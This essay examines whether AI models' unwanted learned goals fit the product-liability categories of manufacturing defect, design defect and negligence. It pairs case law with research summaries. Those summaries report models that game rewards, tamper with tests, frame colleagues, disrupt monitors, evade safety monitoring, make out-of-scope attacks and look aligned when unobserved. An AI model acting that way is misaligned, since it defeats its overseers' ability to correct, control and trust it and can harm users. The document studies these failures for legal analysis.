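# Design defects, manufacturing defects and negligence as frames for emergent AI misbehavior

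## What are the main product-liability claims, and how do they differ?

Under product liability law, those who make or sell a defective product pay for the harm it causes. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges built most of it case by case. Some claims rest on strict liability, where the maker pays even without proof that it was careless, and others rest on negligence, where it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. An injured person may argue that one unit was made incorrectly, that the whole design was too dangerous, that a warning was missing, or that the maker was careless, and lawyers often plead several of these together.

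Judges shaped product-liability claims around products such as bottles, cars and power tools, and the claims are harder to apply to artificial intelligence. A developer trains a model instead of assembling it, and during training the model can acquire a persistent tendency to pursue a goal that the developer neither chose nor wanted. No design document specifies this goal, yet every copy of the model has it, so it does not obviously count as a manufacturing defect, a design defect or negligence. The classification matters because each claim has its own standard of proof.

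### Four claims and one bottle

Most American lawyers start from the wording of the 1998 product-liability volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and its Restatements summarize the common law. Courts do not have to follow them, but many do. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court, in a case about a house fire, declined to adopt the 1998 volume but acknowledged that some of its principles had informed the court's thinking. The volume divides defects into three categories, whereas European law uses one general definition.

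Section 2, reprinted in CALI's open-casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, defines the categories. A product has a manufacturing defect when it "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised" in making and marketing it. It has a design defect when its foreseeable risks "could have been reduced or avoided by the adoption of a reasonable alternative design" and the lack of that alternative "renders the product not reasonably safe". The test for inadequate warnings is the same, with "reasonable instructions or warnings" in place of the alternative design. In each category, the defect must exist at the time of sale or distribution.

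Suppose that a glass bottle of soda bursts and cuts the hand of the woman holding it. Her claim depends on what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Claim | What she must prove | Is careful conduct a defense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| This one bottle had a crack | Manufacturing defect | The bottle departed from the maker's own design when it left the factory, and the crack caused the injury | No |
| The glass is too thin on the whole line | Design defect | Under the 1998 Restatement, a reasonable safer design existed and would have reduced the risk; in California the maker may have to justify its design instead | Not in name, but a reasonable choice of design usually defeats the claim |
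| No label told buyers to keep the bottle out of the heat | Failure to warn | A reasonable warning would have reduced a foreseeable risk | Not in name, but the claim fails if the risk was unforeseeable |
| The bottler skipped an inspection | Negligence | A reasonable bottler would have inspected, and the inspection would have caught the flaw | Yes, a complete one |

A manufacturing defect is the easiest to recognize because the plaintiff (the injured person who sues) can compare the bottle with the maker's own specifications or with the next bottle off the line. In *Myrlak v. Port Auth. of NY and NJ* (1999), the New Jersey Supreme Court explained that she must show that the product was defective, that the defect was present when the product left the maker's hands, and that it caused her injury, but not that the maker was at fault. If she proves this, the bottler is liable even if it has the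 best inspection equipment in the industry and uses it perfectly.

Texas courts require juries in manufacturing-defect cases to decide whether the product deviated from its specifications. In *Ford v. Ledesma* (2007), a pickup with about 4,100 miles on it hit two parked cars after, according to the owner, its drive shaft came loose. A jury awarded him damages, but the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had asked jurors whether the truck was unreasonably dangerous without asking whether it deviated from Ford's specifications. The court reasoned that, without that question, jurors might hold Ford liable for what was really a design defect without the proof Texas law requires for one, that a safer alternative design existed.

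In a design claim, the plaintiff needs a standard other than the maker's own plan, since every bottle on the line matches that plan. Most of the controversy in this area of law is about what that standard should be. A warning claim depends on what the maker could have foreseen and told its customers. If nobody could have known that a sealed bottle might burst in a hot car, the missing label is not a defect under section 2.

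Negligence concerns conduct, as the evidence in the California Supreme Court's *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944) illustrates. Gladys Escola, a waitress, was moving bottles from a case to a refrigerator when the fourth one exploded in her hand. An engineer from the glassmaker testified that his company held about one in every 600 new bottles at 450 pounds per square inch for a minute, against a normal pressure below 50, and he called the tests "pretty near" infallible. But the bottler also refilled used bottles and did not repeat the pressure test on those. The judges wrote that if flaws do develop in used bottles, the bottler has a duty to test them before refilling, and should not reuse them if testing is impractical.

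A plaintiff whose bottle was cracked and was not reasonably inspected can claim both manufacturing defect and negligence. She will usually lead with the manufacturing defect, because proving it doesn't require her to reconstruct what happened inside the plant.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Escola could not say what had been wrong with her bottle. Another employee had thrown the pieces away, and the cause might have been too much gas, a weak spot in the glass, or both. She relied on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule of evidence that allows a jury to infer negligence from the accident. The rule goes back to the English case *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel of flour fell from a merchant's window onto a passer-by.

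In *Escola*, the California Supreme Court set two conditions for inferring negligence: the defendant had exclusive control of the thing that caused the harm, and such accidents do not ordinarily happen without negligence. The first condition was hard to meet because the bottles had been in the restaurant for at least 36 hours. The court accepted control at the time of the alleged negligence, as long as the plaintiff could show that nothing had altered the bottle afterwards. The bottler offered evidence of its precautions, and the court left the jury to decide whether it was enough to dispel the inference.

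The malfunction doctrine is the strict-liability counterpart to res ipsa loquitur, and it lets the jury infer a defect rather than negligence. As the West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals (2023) stated the rule, the product must have failed in a way that would not ordinarily happen without a defect, and the plaintiff must rule out abnormal use and any other reasonable cause. Section 3 of the 1998 Restatement has a similar rule that covers both design and manufacturing defects.

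The New Jersey Supreme Court chose section 3 over res ipsa loquitur in *Myrlak*, where the back of an office chair collapsed after five weeks of use. The plaintiff's expert was not allowed to take the chair apart and could not identify a specific defect. Res ipsa loquitur is a way of proving a lack of care, which a plaintiff in strict liability does not have to prove.

Courts disagree about when plaintiffs can use the malfunction theory. In *Millentine Coates v. Ford Motor Company* (2026), the plaintiff said that the airbags of her 2002 Ford Explorer had gone off by themselves on a highway in the US Virgin Islands. Her expert found old fault codes in the airbag control module, thought them suspicious and proposed opening the module, but nobody did. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a plaintiff cannot use the theory while the product is still available to examine, and added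 that her evidence was speculative in any case. It acknowledged that other courts are split on whether the product must be unavailable. It also listed evidence that can support a claim where the theory applies, including similar accidents with the same product, the timing of the failure and the elimination of other causes.

Texas is even stricter. Its highest court wrote in *Ledesma* that a failure alone does not generally prove a defect. Justice Nathan Hecht had earlier written, in a concurrence in *Ford Motor Company v. Jack Ridgway and Linda Ridgway*, that section 3 does not accurately restate Texas law. Whether a claim over an unexplained accident reaches a jury can therefore depend on the state.

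### How liability became strict

For much of the nineteenth century, an injured buyer could rarely sue a manufacturer. Under the rule of privity, which American courts took from the English case of *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), only someone who had a contract with the maker could bring a claim, and most buyers dealt with a shop. *Differentiating Strict Products Liability's Cost-Benefit Analysis from Negligence* (Rothstein and Coleman, 2022) recounts that courts first made exceptions for poisons and other inherently dangerous goods, and that New York's highest court then largely abandoned the rule in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916). The claim against Buick was still one of negligence. According to the opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, Buick had bought a car wheel made of defective wood from another company, and no one carried out an inspection that would have exposed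 the flaw.

Strict liability first appeared as a minority view in *Escola*, where Justice Roger Traynor agreed that the waitress should win but argued that negligence was the wrong reason. An injured person, he wrote, can seldom identify the cause of a defect, because she cannot know the manufacturing process as the maker does. The loss may ruin her, while the maker can insure against it and spread the cost over all its customers through the price. The maker, unlike the public, can also anticipate hazards and guard against their return. Traynor added that res ipsa loquitur already came close to strict liability, because it let the jury decide whether the maker's evidence of care, however strong, had dispelled the inference of negligence. He argued that courts should impose strict liability openly.

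Nineteen years later, Traynor wrote the California Supreme Court's unanimous opinion in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963). William Greenman was turning a piece of wood on a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe, when the wood flew out and struck his forehead. The manufacturer argued that he had given notice of a broken warranty too late. Traynor answered that its liability did not depend on a warranty, because a manufacturer is strictly liable for injuries from a defect in a product that it sells knowing buyers will not inspect it. The purpose, he wrote, was to ensure that the cost of injuries was borne by manufacturers "rather than by the injured persons who are powerless to protect themselves". Greenman's experts had blamed inadequate set screws and said that better ways of fastening the machine existed. That was evidence about its design as much as its construction, and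 the court saw no need to decide which was defective.

The American Law Institute took up the idea in section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965). Under it, a commercial seller of a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user was liable even if it had exercised all possible care, and even to people who had bought nothing from it. Most states adopted the section. The section did not distinguish flawed units from bad designs, and scholars still dispute how far its drafters were considering design defects.

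The reasons for strict liability fit manufacturing defects best. Keating, in *Is the Third Restatement of Design Defect a Defective Product?*, explains that manufacturers are good insurers against these defects because they are rare, strike users more or less independently, and cause broadly similar injuries. A small increase in the price of every unit therefore covers the few people who get hurt. A design defect is a different risk to insure because it is present in every unit, so the claims may arrive together. Manufacturing defects are also harder to prove, since the victim has to trace what happened to one unit, often after it is gone, whereas a plaintiff who attacks a design can examine any other unit.

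### Two tests for a dangerous design

A jury cannot judge a design by comparing it with the maker's plan, so it needs another standard. The best-known one comes from the California Supreme Court's decision in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978). Ray Barker was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader on sloping ground when the load seemed to tip. He jumped off, and falling lumber hit him. His expert said the loader should have had outriggers, arms that extend to the ground to steady the machine. The defendants replied that no competing loader of similar lifting height had them. The jury found for the defendants, but the Supreme Court reversed because the trial judge had defined a defect too narrowly. It set out two tests for a design defect, and a plaintiff can win under either one.

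Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product "failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect" in a foreseeable use. The test is easy to apply to a soda bottle, which nobody expects to burst in the hand, but much harder to apply to a loader, because an ordinary person has no idea how safe the machine could be. Used alone, the test could also excuse obvious dangers, because buyers expect them, yet the same court had already allowed a claim over a power mower with a visible unguarded hole.

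Under the other test, the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits. The judges in *Barker* listed the gravity and likelihood of the danger, the feasibility and cost of a safer design, and any drawbacks of the safer design. Suppose thicker glass would add one cent to each of ten million thin bottles a year, or $100,000, and prevent twenty injuries that cost $10,000 each, or $200,000. The thin design would fail the test. If thicker glass added three cents a bottle, or $300,000, the thin design would pass, even though the same twenty people would be hurt.

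This is very close to the usual account of negligence. Under the Hand formula, named after the judge Learned Hand, a person is careless if they omit a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. The bottler's $100,000 and $200,000 can be used in that formula unchanged. Lawyers for the plaintiffs' side told the California court that any such weighing "rings of negligence".

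In reply, the court identified two remaining differences between the claims. The first was the burden of proof. Once Barker had shown that the design caused his injury, the manufacturer had to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks, because it had the technical evidence. If neither side could produce reliable figures on thicker glass, the bottler would lose. The second was the use of hindsight. Suppose that a new washing process slowly weakens thin glass and that no one could have known this when the bottles were sold. A bottler that acted reasonably would not be negligent, but a California jury could still judge the design unsafe in hindsight.

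Section 2 of the 1998 Restatement removes most of that difference. It covers only foreseeable risks, which rules out liability for the unknown effect of the washing process, and it requires the plaintiff to propose the reasonable alternative design. In *The Unappreciated Congruity of the Second and Third Torts Restatements*, Green (2009) defends the change as consistent with section 402A but concedes that the standard "reflects a negligence balancing". Critics he cites regard the change as an added burden on plaintiffs and a retreat from *Greenman*. Keating objects that courts were deeply divided in 1998, as they still are, and that the Institute chose one side while presenting its choice as a summary of existing law. *Barker* alone shows he is right that the new rule was not the law everywhere. Rothstein and Coleman reject the further claim that weighing costs and benefits must amount to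 negligence, and they describe five possible standards that keep the weighing but are stricter than negligence.

None of this affected manufacturing defects, such as a cracked bottle. Inspection good enough to catch the last flawed bottle in ten million might cost far more than the injury it prevents, and a jury weighing costs against benefits would excuse the bottler for skipping it. Under section 2, the bottler is still liable for that injury.

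## How does a model acquire a goal its developer did not choose?

A plaintiff with a cracked bottle can compare it with the bottler's specifications. No comparable document exists for the internal workings of an AI model, because no person wrote them. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) contrasts models with traditional software, where programmers write out how the program turns an input into an output. A model instead computes its output using a vast array of numbers, called weights, and an automated training process sets their values. Developers design the process and then check the result.

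A model can learn an unwanted goal because the reward used in training measures the wrong thing, because a goal that fits the training examples produces unintended behavior in new situations, or because training on one narrow kind of bad behavior causes bad behavior in unrelated areas. The word "goal" here does not imply that the model has a mind.

### What developers choose and what training finds

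In pretraining, the first stage of training, engineers collect an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and choose an architecture, the high-level structure that organizes the weights. Ramakrishnan describes architectures as largely the product of human design, unlike the weights, which start out more or less random. A learning algorithm gives the model the start of a sentence, such as "The cat sat on a", compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the prediction slightly better next time. After very many repetitions, the model predicts text well but can do nothing else.

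Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, human or AI annotators collect examples of good answers, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so the model gives similar answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a reward function scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The score may come from a second model that stands in for human judges, or from an automatic check, such as running a program's tests. Developers usually add a system prompt, standing instructions that steer the finished model without changing its weights.

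Developers choose the data, the architecture, the rewards and the tests, and training finds weights that do well on them. Sometimes training produces useful behavior that nobody asked for. Ramakrishnan notes that models trained against automatic checks began to write out long chains of intermediate reasoning before answering, because this raised their success rate on hard problems. Training can produce unwanted behavior in the same way.

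### When the reward measures the wrong thing

A reward only approximates what the developer wants. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes what happened when one reward was slightly off. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked it for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not look alarming until GPT-5.4, when staff and users noticed many more mentions of creatures.

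OpenAI found that the "Nerdy" personality, an optional playful style, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The company had designed a reward to encourage that style. An audit found that the reward also favored the creature words, which nobody had intended: in 76.2% of the datasets, answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than answers to the same problem without them.

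The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop, in which the model produces a rewarded tic more often, some of those outputs become training data, and the tic grows stronger. The next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training when the company found the cause, so it had the habit too. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. It also added an instruction to suppress those words for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool.

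The goblin case is useful here because it comes from a commercial product with a very large number of users, and the developer could later reconstruct most of what caused it. However, a fondness for goblins is hardly a goal, and it harmed nobody.

The more serious form is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. A coding model rewarded for passing tests may learn to tamper with the tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats "specification gaming" and "reward tampering" as closely related terms. It argues that once a model can reason about how its developer evaluates it, reward hacking becomes more than a collection of local bugs.

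### When the wrong goal fits every training example

Even a reward that is right in every training example can produce the wrong goal, because several goals may fit the same examples. Suppose a developer trains a customer-service model to grant refunds according to company policy, and in the training data the customers who deserve refunds are the same ones who attach receipts. A model that learned to refund anyone with a receipt would score as well as one that learned the policy. The difference would appear only when the two groups differed, for example when a customer attached a forged receipt.

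When a model learns a goal its developer did not choose, researchers call it goal misgeneralization. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work showing that models often exploit shortcuts in their training data instead of learning the intended task. Goal misgeneralization is hard to detect with tests that resemble the training data, because the intended and learned goals lead to the same answers there. A tester has to construct a case in which the two goals conflict.

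*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) distinguishes doing what the developers want from doing what the grader (the program or model that assigns the reward) will score highly, two goals that normally coincide. Its method changes a model's beliefs about what graders and other authorities prefer, then measures how the model's choices change. The study applied this method to OpenAI's o3 during reinforcement learning for capabilities, without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's choices increasingly favored the grader's preferences as training went on, while its behavior in comparisons without a grader changed relatively little.

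OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Training this model specifically to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. The method measures how strongly a model responds to a conflict that the researchers set up, not how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

### When narrow training spreads

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a model badly in one area, even a small amount, can affect its behavior in others. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

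Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to eight other fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each field they generated 6,000 questions with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They put 44 unrelated questions to the fine-tuned models and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The models trained on wrong answers became misaligned in every field, and none of the models trained on correct answers did. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice responded with a list that began with robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

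Emergently misaligned models still give mostly ordinary answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models, one fine-tuned narrowly on medicine, one on finance and one on sports. Each model answered 168 questions outside its field eight times, for 1,344 answers. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% for the medicine model, 34.5% for the finance model and 27.3% for the sports model.

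Models can become broadly misaligned without copying bad answers. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate responses. Broad misalignment still appeared in many of the fields they tested, even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer. They take this as a sign that training draws on something already present in the model. They also compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a feature that they labeled a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehavior in the fine-tuned models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this reading, because its method extracts the relevant pattern before any misaligned model exists. On this account,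 a few thousand bad examples bring out a malicious character that the model had already learned, presumably from human text, rather than teaching it a new one.

The experiments used artificial data, and Wang and colleagues found weaker effects under more natural conditions. Fine-tuning on data written by people produced broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Learning to cheat on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not produce broad misalignment.

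### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) reported that models which learned to cheat in the company's own coding environments became misaligned on unrelated tests. The researchers first taught the models about the cheats, either by describing them in the prompt or by training on synthetic documents about them, and then trained the models on coding tasks with reinforcement learning.

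Outsiders could not check this on Claude because they do not have its weights or training environments. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) therefore repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models, two from the Olmo family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. They built coding problems with three known loopholes.

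In one version, the models were told about the loopholes and asked not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most settings. In another version, the models learned about the loopholes from about 70,000 synthetic documents and received no hints during reinforcement learning. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The researchers report consistent reward hacking but inconsistent emergent misalignment, meaning that cheating did not reliably lead to wider misconduct. Averaged over six tests, misalignment in the document-trained Olmo models was between 5.7% and 12.8%, and most of the increase came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague. The smaller Olmo model also became slightly more misaligned in a control run with the loopholes closed. When the researchers combined documents and hints, misalignment rose in three models and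 fell in the fourth.

In a larger experiment at Anthropic, described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model in the company's large Opus class on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. They regard this as a plausible picture of a training run at a developer that had made little effort to prevent reward hacking. In simulated security tests, the model attacked systems outside the permitted scope to obtain an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. The model they started from never carried out an unauthorized attack in the same tests.

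Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking is a plausible risk factor behind the 2026 incidents in which test agents reached outside systems. An experiment can establish that reward hacking is capable of producing this conduct, but a plaintiff would find it harder to prove that it did so in a particular commercial model.

### Whether tests catch it and repairs remove it

Some unwanted tendencies are easy to see. A few dozen general questions were enough to expose them in the models that Betley's group and Wang's group had fine-tuned. Standard testing misses others. OpenAI noted that the goblins, unlike most bugs, did not show up as a collapsing test score or a spike in a training metric. User complaints prompted the first investigation, as they did in 2025 when an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering.

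Misalignment was harder still to detect in the model that Qi and colleagues trained. The model misbehaved when there was a clear grader to satisfy but appeared aligned in evaluations without one. They write that it would be very hard to tell from ordinary behavioral tests that anything was wrong, and they call for new techniques, including ones that examine a model's internal workings. Wang and colleagues offer some support for examining internal workings, since their toxic-persona feature sometimes signaled that training was producing misalignment before the model's sampled answers did.

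Repairs can look very effective. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and found that fine-tuning it on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment on their test questions. Another approach is to change the original training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the bad examples during training and removes it afterwards. The model learns to associate the bad behavior with the instruction and behaves much better when the instruction is absent. In one reinforcement learning experiment, this method reportedly cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%.

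*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the inoculation to before post-training. After fine-tuning on risky advice, one version still gave misaligned answers 21% of the time within the field of the training data, compared with 49% without the treatment. Outside that field, the rate was 17%, compared with 41%.

A model that scores near zero on misalignment tests may still be misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), by Dubiński and colleagues, examined three common repairs: mixing harmless data into the training set, fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation. All three reduced misalignment on standard tests, but after any of them it could still reappear when a prompt contained certain contextual cues.

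*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) partly explains which prompts revive the behavior. The strongest are those that put the model into an internal state similar to the one it was in under the inoculation instruction. Similarity of internal states predicted this better than similarity of wording. A developer that tests with ordinary questions could therefore conclude that a repair had worked and release a model that still misbehaves under some conditions.

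### The same recipe, run twice

Training involves some chance, because a random seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, affects details such as the order in which the model sees its examples. An unwanted goal would resemble a manufacturing defect, like a crack in one bottle, if only some seeds produced a dangerous model, and a design defect, like glass that is too thin in every bottle, if every run did.

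The evidence lies between the two. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed. But every run produced a model substantially more harmful than the one it started from.

Golechha and colleagues ran each of their models with two seeds. These are their results for the Olmo models that learned to cheat from synthetic documents:

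| Model and run | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first seed | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second seed | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first seed | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second seed | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The averages for each pair are fairly close, but the kinds of misconduct differ. Two runs per model are too few to show how wide the variation is. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) similarly reports that models trained with the same recipe fail against different jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

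Other findings suggest that the training setup matters more than chance. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tried several learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning task and found no run that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned overall. It also reports that the model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning could predict, question by question, how aligned its answers would be afterwards. The work on persona features cites similar evidence that independently trained misaligned models end up with nearly the same internal direction. The data and rewards seem to determine whether a broad tendency appears, while chance affects its strength and the situations in which it shows.

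### What a lawyer would have to work with

Developers train a model once and copy the weights, so every copy has whatever tendency the training run produced. Users of a closed model such as ChatGPT send their questions to weights that the developer controls and do not receive a copy.

Copies of a model with identical weights can still behave differently. Models usually generate text with some randomness, and according to one estimate cited in the jailbreak study, this randomness changes whether a model refuses or complies on about a quarter of prompts. System prompts also differ between products. Customers can fine-tune their own versions, which changes the weights, and a developer that has published its weights can no longer correct the copies. A plaintiff may therefore be unable to reproduce the answer that harmed her, even on the same model.

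The developer also has no blueprint that sets out in advance what the weights should be. It can hand over its data, training code, reward functions and test results, and the goblin case suggests how much those records may reveal. Researchers can recover parts of the mechanism afterwards, but the work is slow. Wang and colleagues started with 2.1 million internal features of GPT-4o, narrowed them to 1,000 candidates and ended with ten that most strongly controlled the misbehavior.

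The closest thing to a plan is the model specification, a developer's written statement of how its model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These documents describe conduct in ordinary language. The passage of the constitution that Ramakrishnan quotes, for example, defines whose instructions Claude should give weight to, including those of businesses that build on Anthropic's platform and people who use their products. A lawyer can compare a model's answer with such a document and argue that they conflict. Unlike an engineering drawing, however, the document does not explain how the model produces its answers, and two models with very different weights could both comply with it.

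The test record can also help either side. If a tendency appeared in answers to general questions before release, the developer had the evidence in its files. If it appeared only under an unusual cue, the files may contain only good results, and the dispute will be over which further tests the developer should have run.

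## Is an unwanted learned goal a manufacturing defect?

Suppose a developer writes in its model specification that the model should urge anyone who reports dangerous symptoms to get medical help. During training, human reviewers give slightly higher scores to reassuring answers, and the model learns to reassure people. After release, a man describes chest pain and the model tells him it is probably indigestion. He stays at home and suffers permanent heart damage.

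His lawyer would like to call this a manufacturing defect. The developer never chose the tendency, and its specification forbids the reply. If the specification is the intended design, the model "departs from its intended design" under section 2 of the 1998 Restatement, and the developer is liable however carefully it trained and tested the model. Unlike in a design claim, the man would not have to propose a safer way to train it.

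The developer will answer that every copy of the model has the same tendency, whereas manufacturing defects usually affect particular units. It will add that the specification may not be a design, because it describes how the model should behave and not how to build it.

### The specification as a blueprint

Section 2 does not require a design to be a drawing or a list of measurements. An instruction to send people with chest pain to a doctor is precise enough for a jury to compare with a transcript. The comparison is more persuasive if the developer used the document in training, for example to score answers, because it then served as a production instruction.

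In *Escola*, Justice Traynor supported strict liability mainly because an injured person can seldom identify the cause of a defect. That reason also applies to models, and more strongly, since even the developer may struggle to trace a reply back to its cause in training. Ramakrishnan thinks it arguable that a plaintiff should recover without further proof of carelessness when a model clearly malfunctions, for example by validating a psychotic user's delusions or encouraging a suicide. But he would classify strict liability in such cases as liability for design defects, and he thinks a malfunction rule within negligence could achieve most of the same result.

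Keating's insurance argument fits less well, because it assumes that injuries are rare and independent. A goal present in every copy of a model can injure many people in the same way at about the same time, as a bad design can.

A harder problem is that the specification describes outcomes. The maker of the loader in *Barker* surely intended it not to tip over. If "does not tip over" were part of the design, every loader that tipped would have a manufacturing defect, and Barker would not have needed expert testimony about outriggers. Almost every design defect would become a manufacturing defect, because almost no company intends its products to hurt people. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial in *Ledesma* to prevent this kind of confusion.

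A plaintiff therefore has to show that a model specification is more like an engineering drawing than like the loader company's hope. The argument is stronger if the specification is detailed and was used in training. It also helps the plaintiff that the developer has no more exact plan to offer, because nobody wrote down what the weights should be. The loader company, by contrast, could prove that its machine matched its drawings.

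### Is training a kind of manufacturing?

Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, argues that AI development has no step like the one in a factory, where engineers hand a finished and tested design to the plant. Developers train, test and tune a system repeatedly, and a system that stops learning before release becomes fixed only at the end of this process. A system that keeps learning from its users is never finished, so treating the date of sale as the end of its manufacture would be a legal fiction. Tschider concludes that design and manufacture merge, although the law applies different standards of proof to them. One court could therefore hold a developer strictly liable while another rejects a manufacturing claim because it describes similar work differently.

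Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, proposes that the line between design and manufacturing defects depends on what counts as the "product". On a broad reading, the product includes the trained parameters (the weights) and the training process that produced them, so a mistake in the algorithm or the training is a design mistake. On a narrow reading, the product is only the parameters and the operations that turn an input into an output. Training data then resembles a component used in production, like the sand used to make a glass bottle, and flawed data could be a manufacturing defect. Herbosch thinks the right reading depends on the circumstances, such as whether the developer or the deployer (the business that puts the system to use) did most of the training.

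He prefers the manufacturing label for economic reasons. He thinks developers should normally pay for all the harm their AI agents cause, because this would push them to improve performance and give proper warnings. He makes exceptions for harm that follows from a deployer's informed and voluntary choice, and for systems whose benefits go largely to outsiders. Design defect law falls short of this because the victim or the deployer bears the loss if the developer behaved reasonably. Classifying poor training data or other inadequate training as a manufacturing defect would in many cases make the developer strictly liable.

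This is a proposal for changing the law. Herbosch says that no established case law treats training data this way and that the errors of imperfect AI systems usually count as design defects. His other option is to apply the reasonable-alternative-design test rigorously and to count a design without any AI as an alternative.

His argument has a gap. On the narrow reading, the design consists of the model's specific parameters, so a released model cannot depart from its design. The plaintiff needs a different set of parameters for comparison, presumably those that good data would have produced, but nobody has seen them. A developer could approximate them by training again without the bad data, but that would be expensive for a large model, and chance would make the second model slightly different anyway.

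The proposal also covers only some unwanted goals. A model can learn the wrong goal from data in which every example is correct, as the refund model did when all the deserving customers happened to attach receipts. In the chest-pain case, the reviewers sincerely preferred the reassuring answers, and nothing in the data was corrupt. Herbosch's wider category of "inadequate training" could include both cases, but a jury would need a standard for what counts as adequate. If that standard is how a reasonable developer would have trained the model, the claim is in substance a negligence claim.

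### A flaw that every copy shares

Ramakrishnan doubts that a model's malfunctions are manufacturing defects, because lawyers generally understand a manufacturing defect as a flaw in the construction of a particular product, not in a whole product line. He cites a list of such defects from earlier work on self-driving cars by Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University. The list includes contaminated materials or parts, faulty assembly and improper packaging.

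The definition does not require a defective unit to differ from the others, however. Suppose a bottler's drawings call for glass four millimeters thick, but a worker sets the machine to three on the first day of production and nobody notices until the line closes. The bottles all match, but they depart from the drawings, so they have a manufacturing defect under the wording of section 2. If the drawings had called for three millimeters, the same bottles would have a design defect.

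A tendency shared by every copy of a model may therefore still be a manufacturing defect, but the plaintiff's evidence is weaker. The owner of a cracked bottle can compare it with the maker's plan or with other bottles, while a person injured by the model can compare it only with the plan.

It is also unclear whether one unit of a model is the weights as a whole, one customer's copy of them, or a single reply. Courts have had no reason to make such a choice for bottles. The following cases show why the choice matters.

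### Five test cases

| Case | Unit | Intended design | Manufacturing defect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error damages one released copy during compression | The damaged copy | The correctly compressed weights | Yes |
| A fault corrupts a batch of training data | The trained model | The data the developer meant to use | Probably |
| One training run turns out differently from its siblings | The model from that run | The training recipe, or written acceptance limits | Only if it breaks a written limit |
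| The model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 conversations | The model, or the single reply | An accepted error rate, or the specification | Not if the unit is the model |
| Every copy has an unwanted goal | The model | The specification | Only if a statement of outcomes counts as a design |

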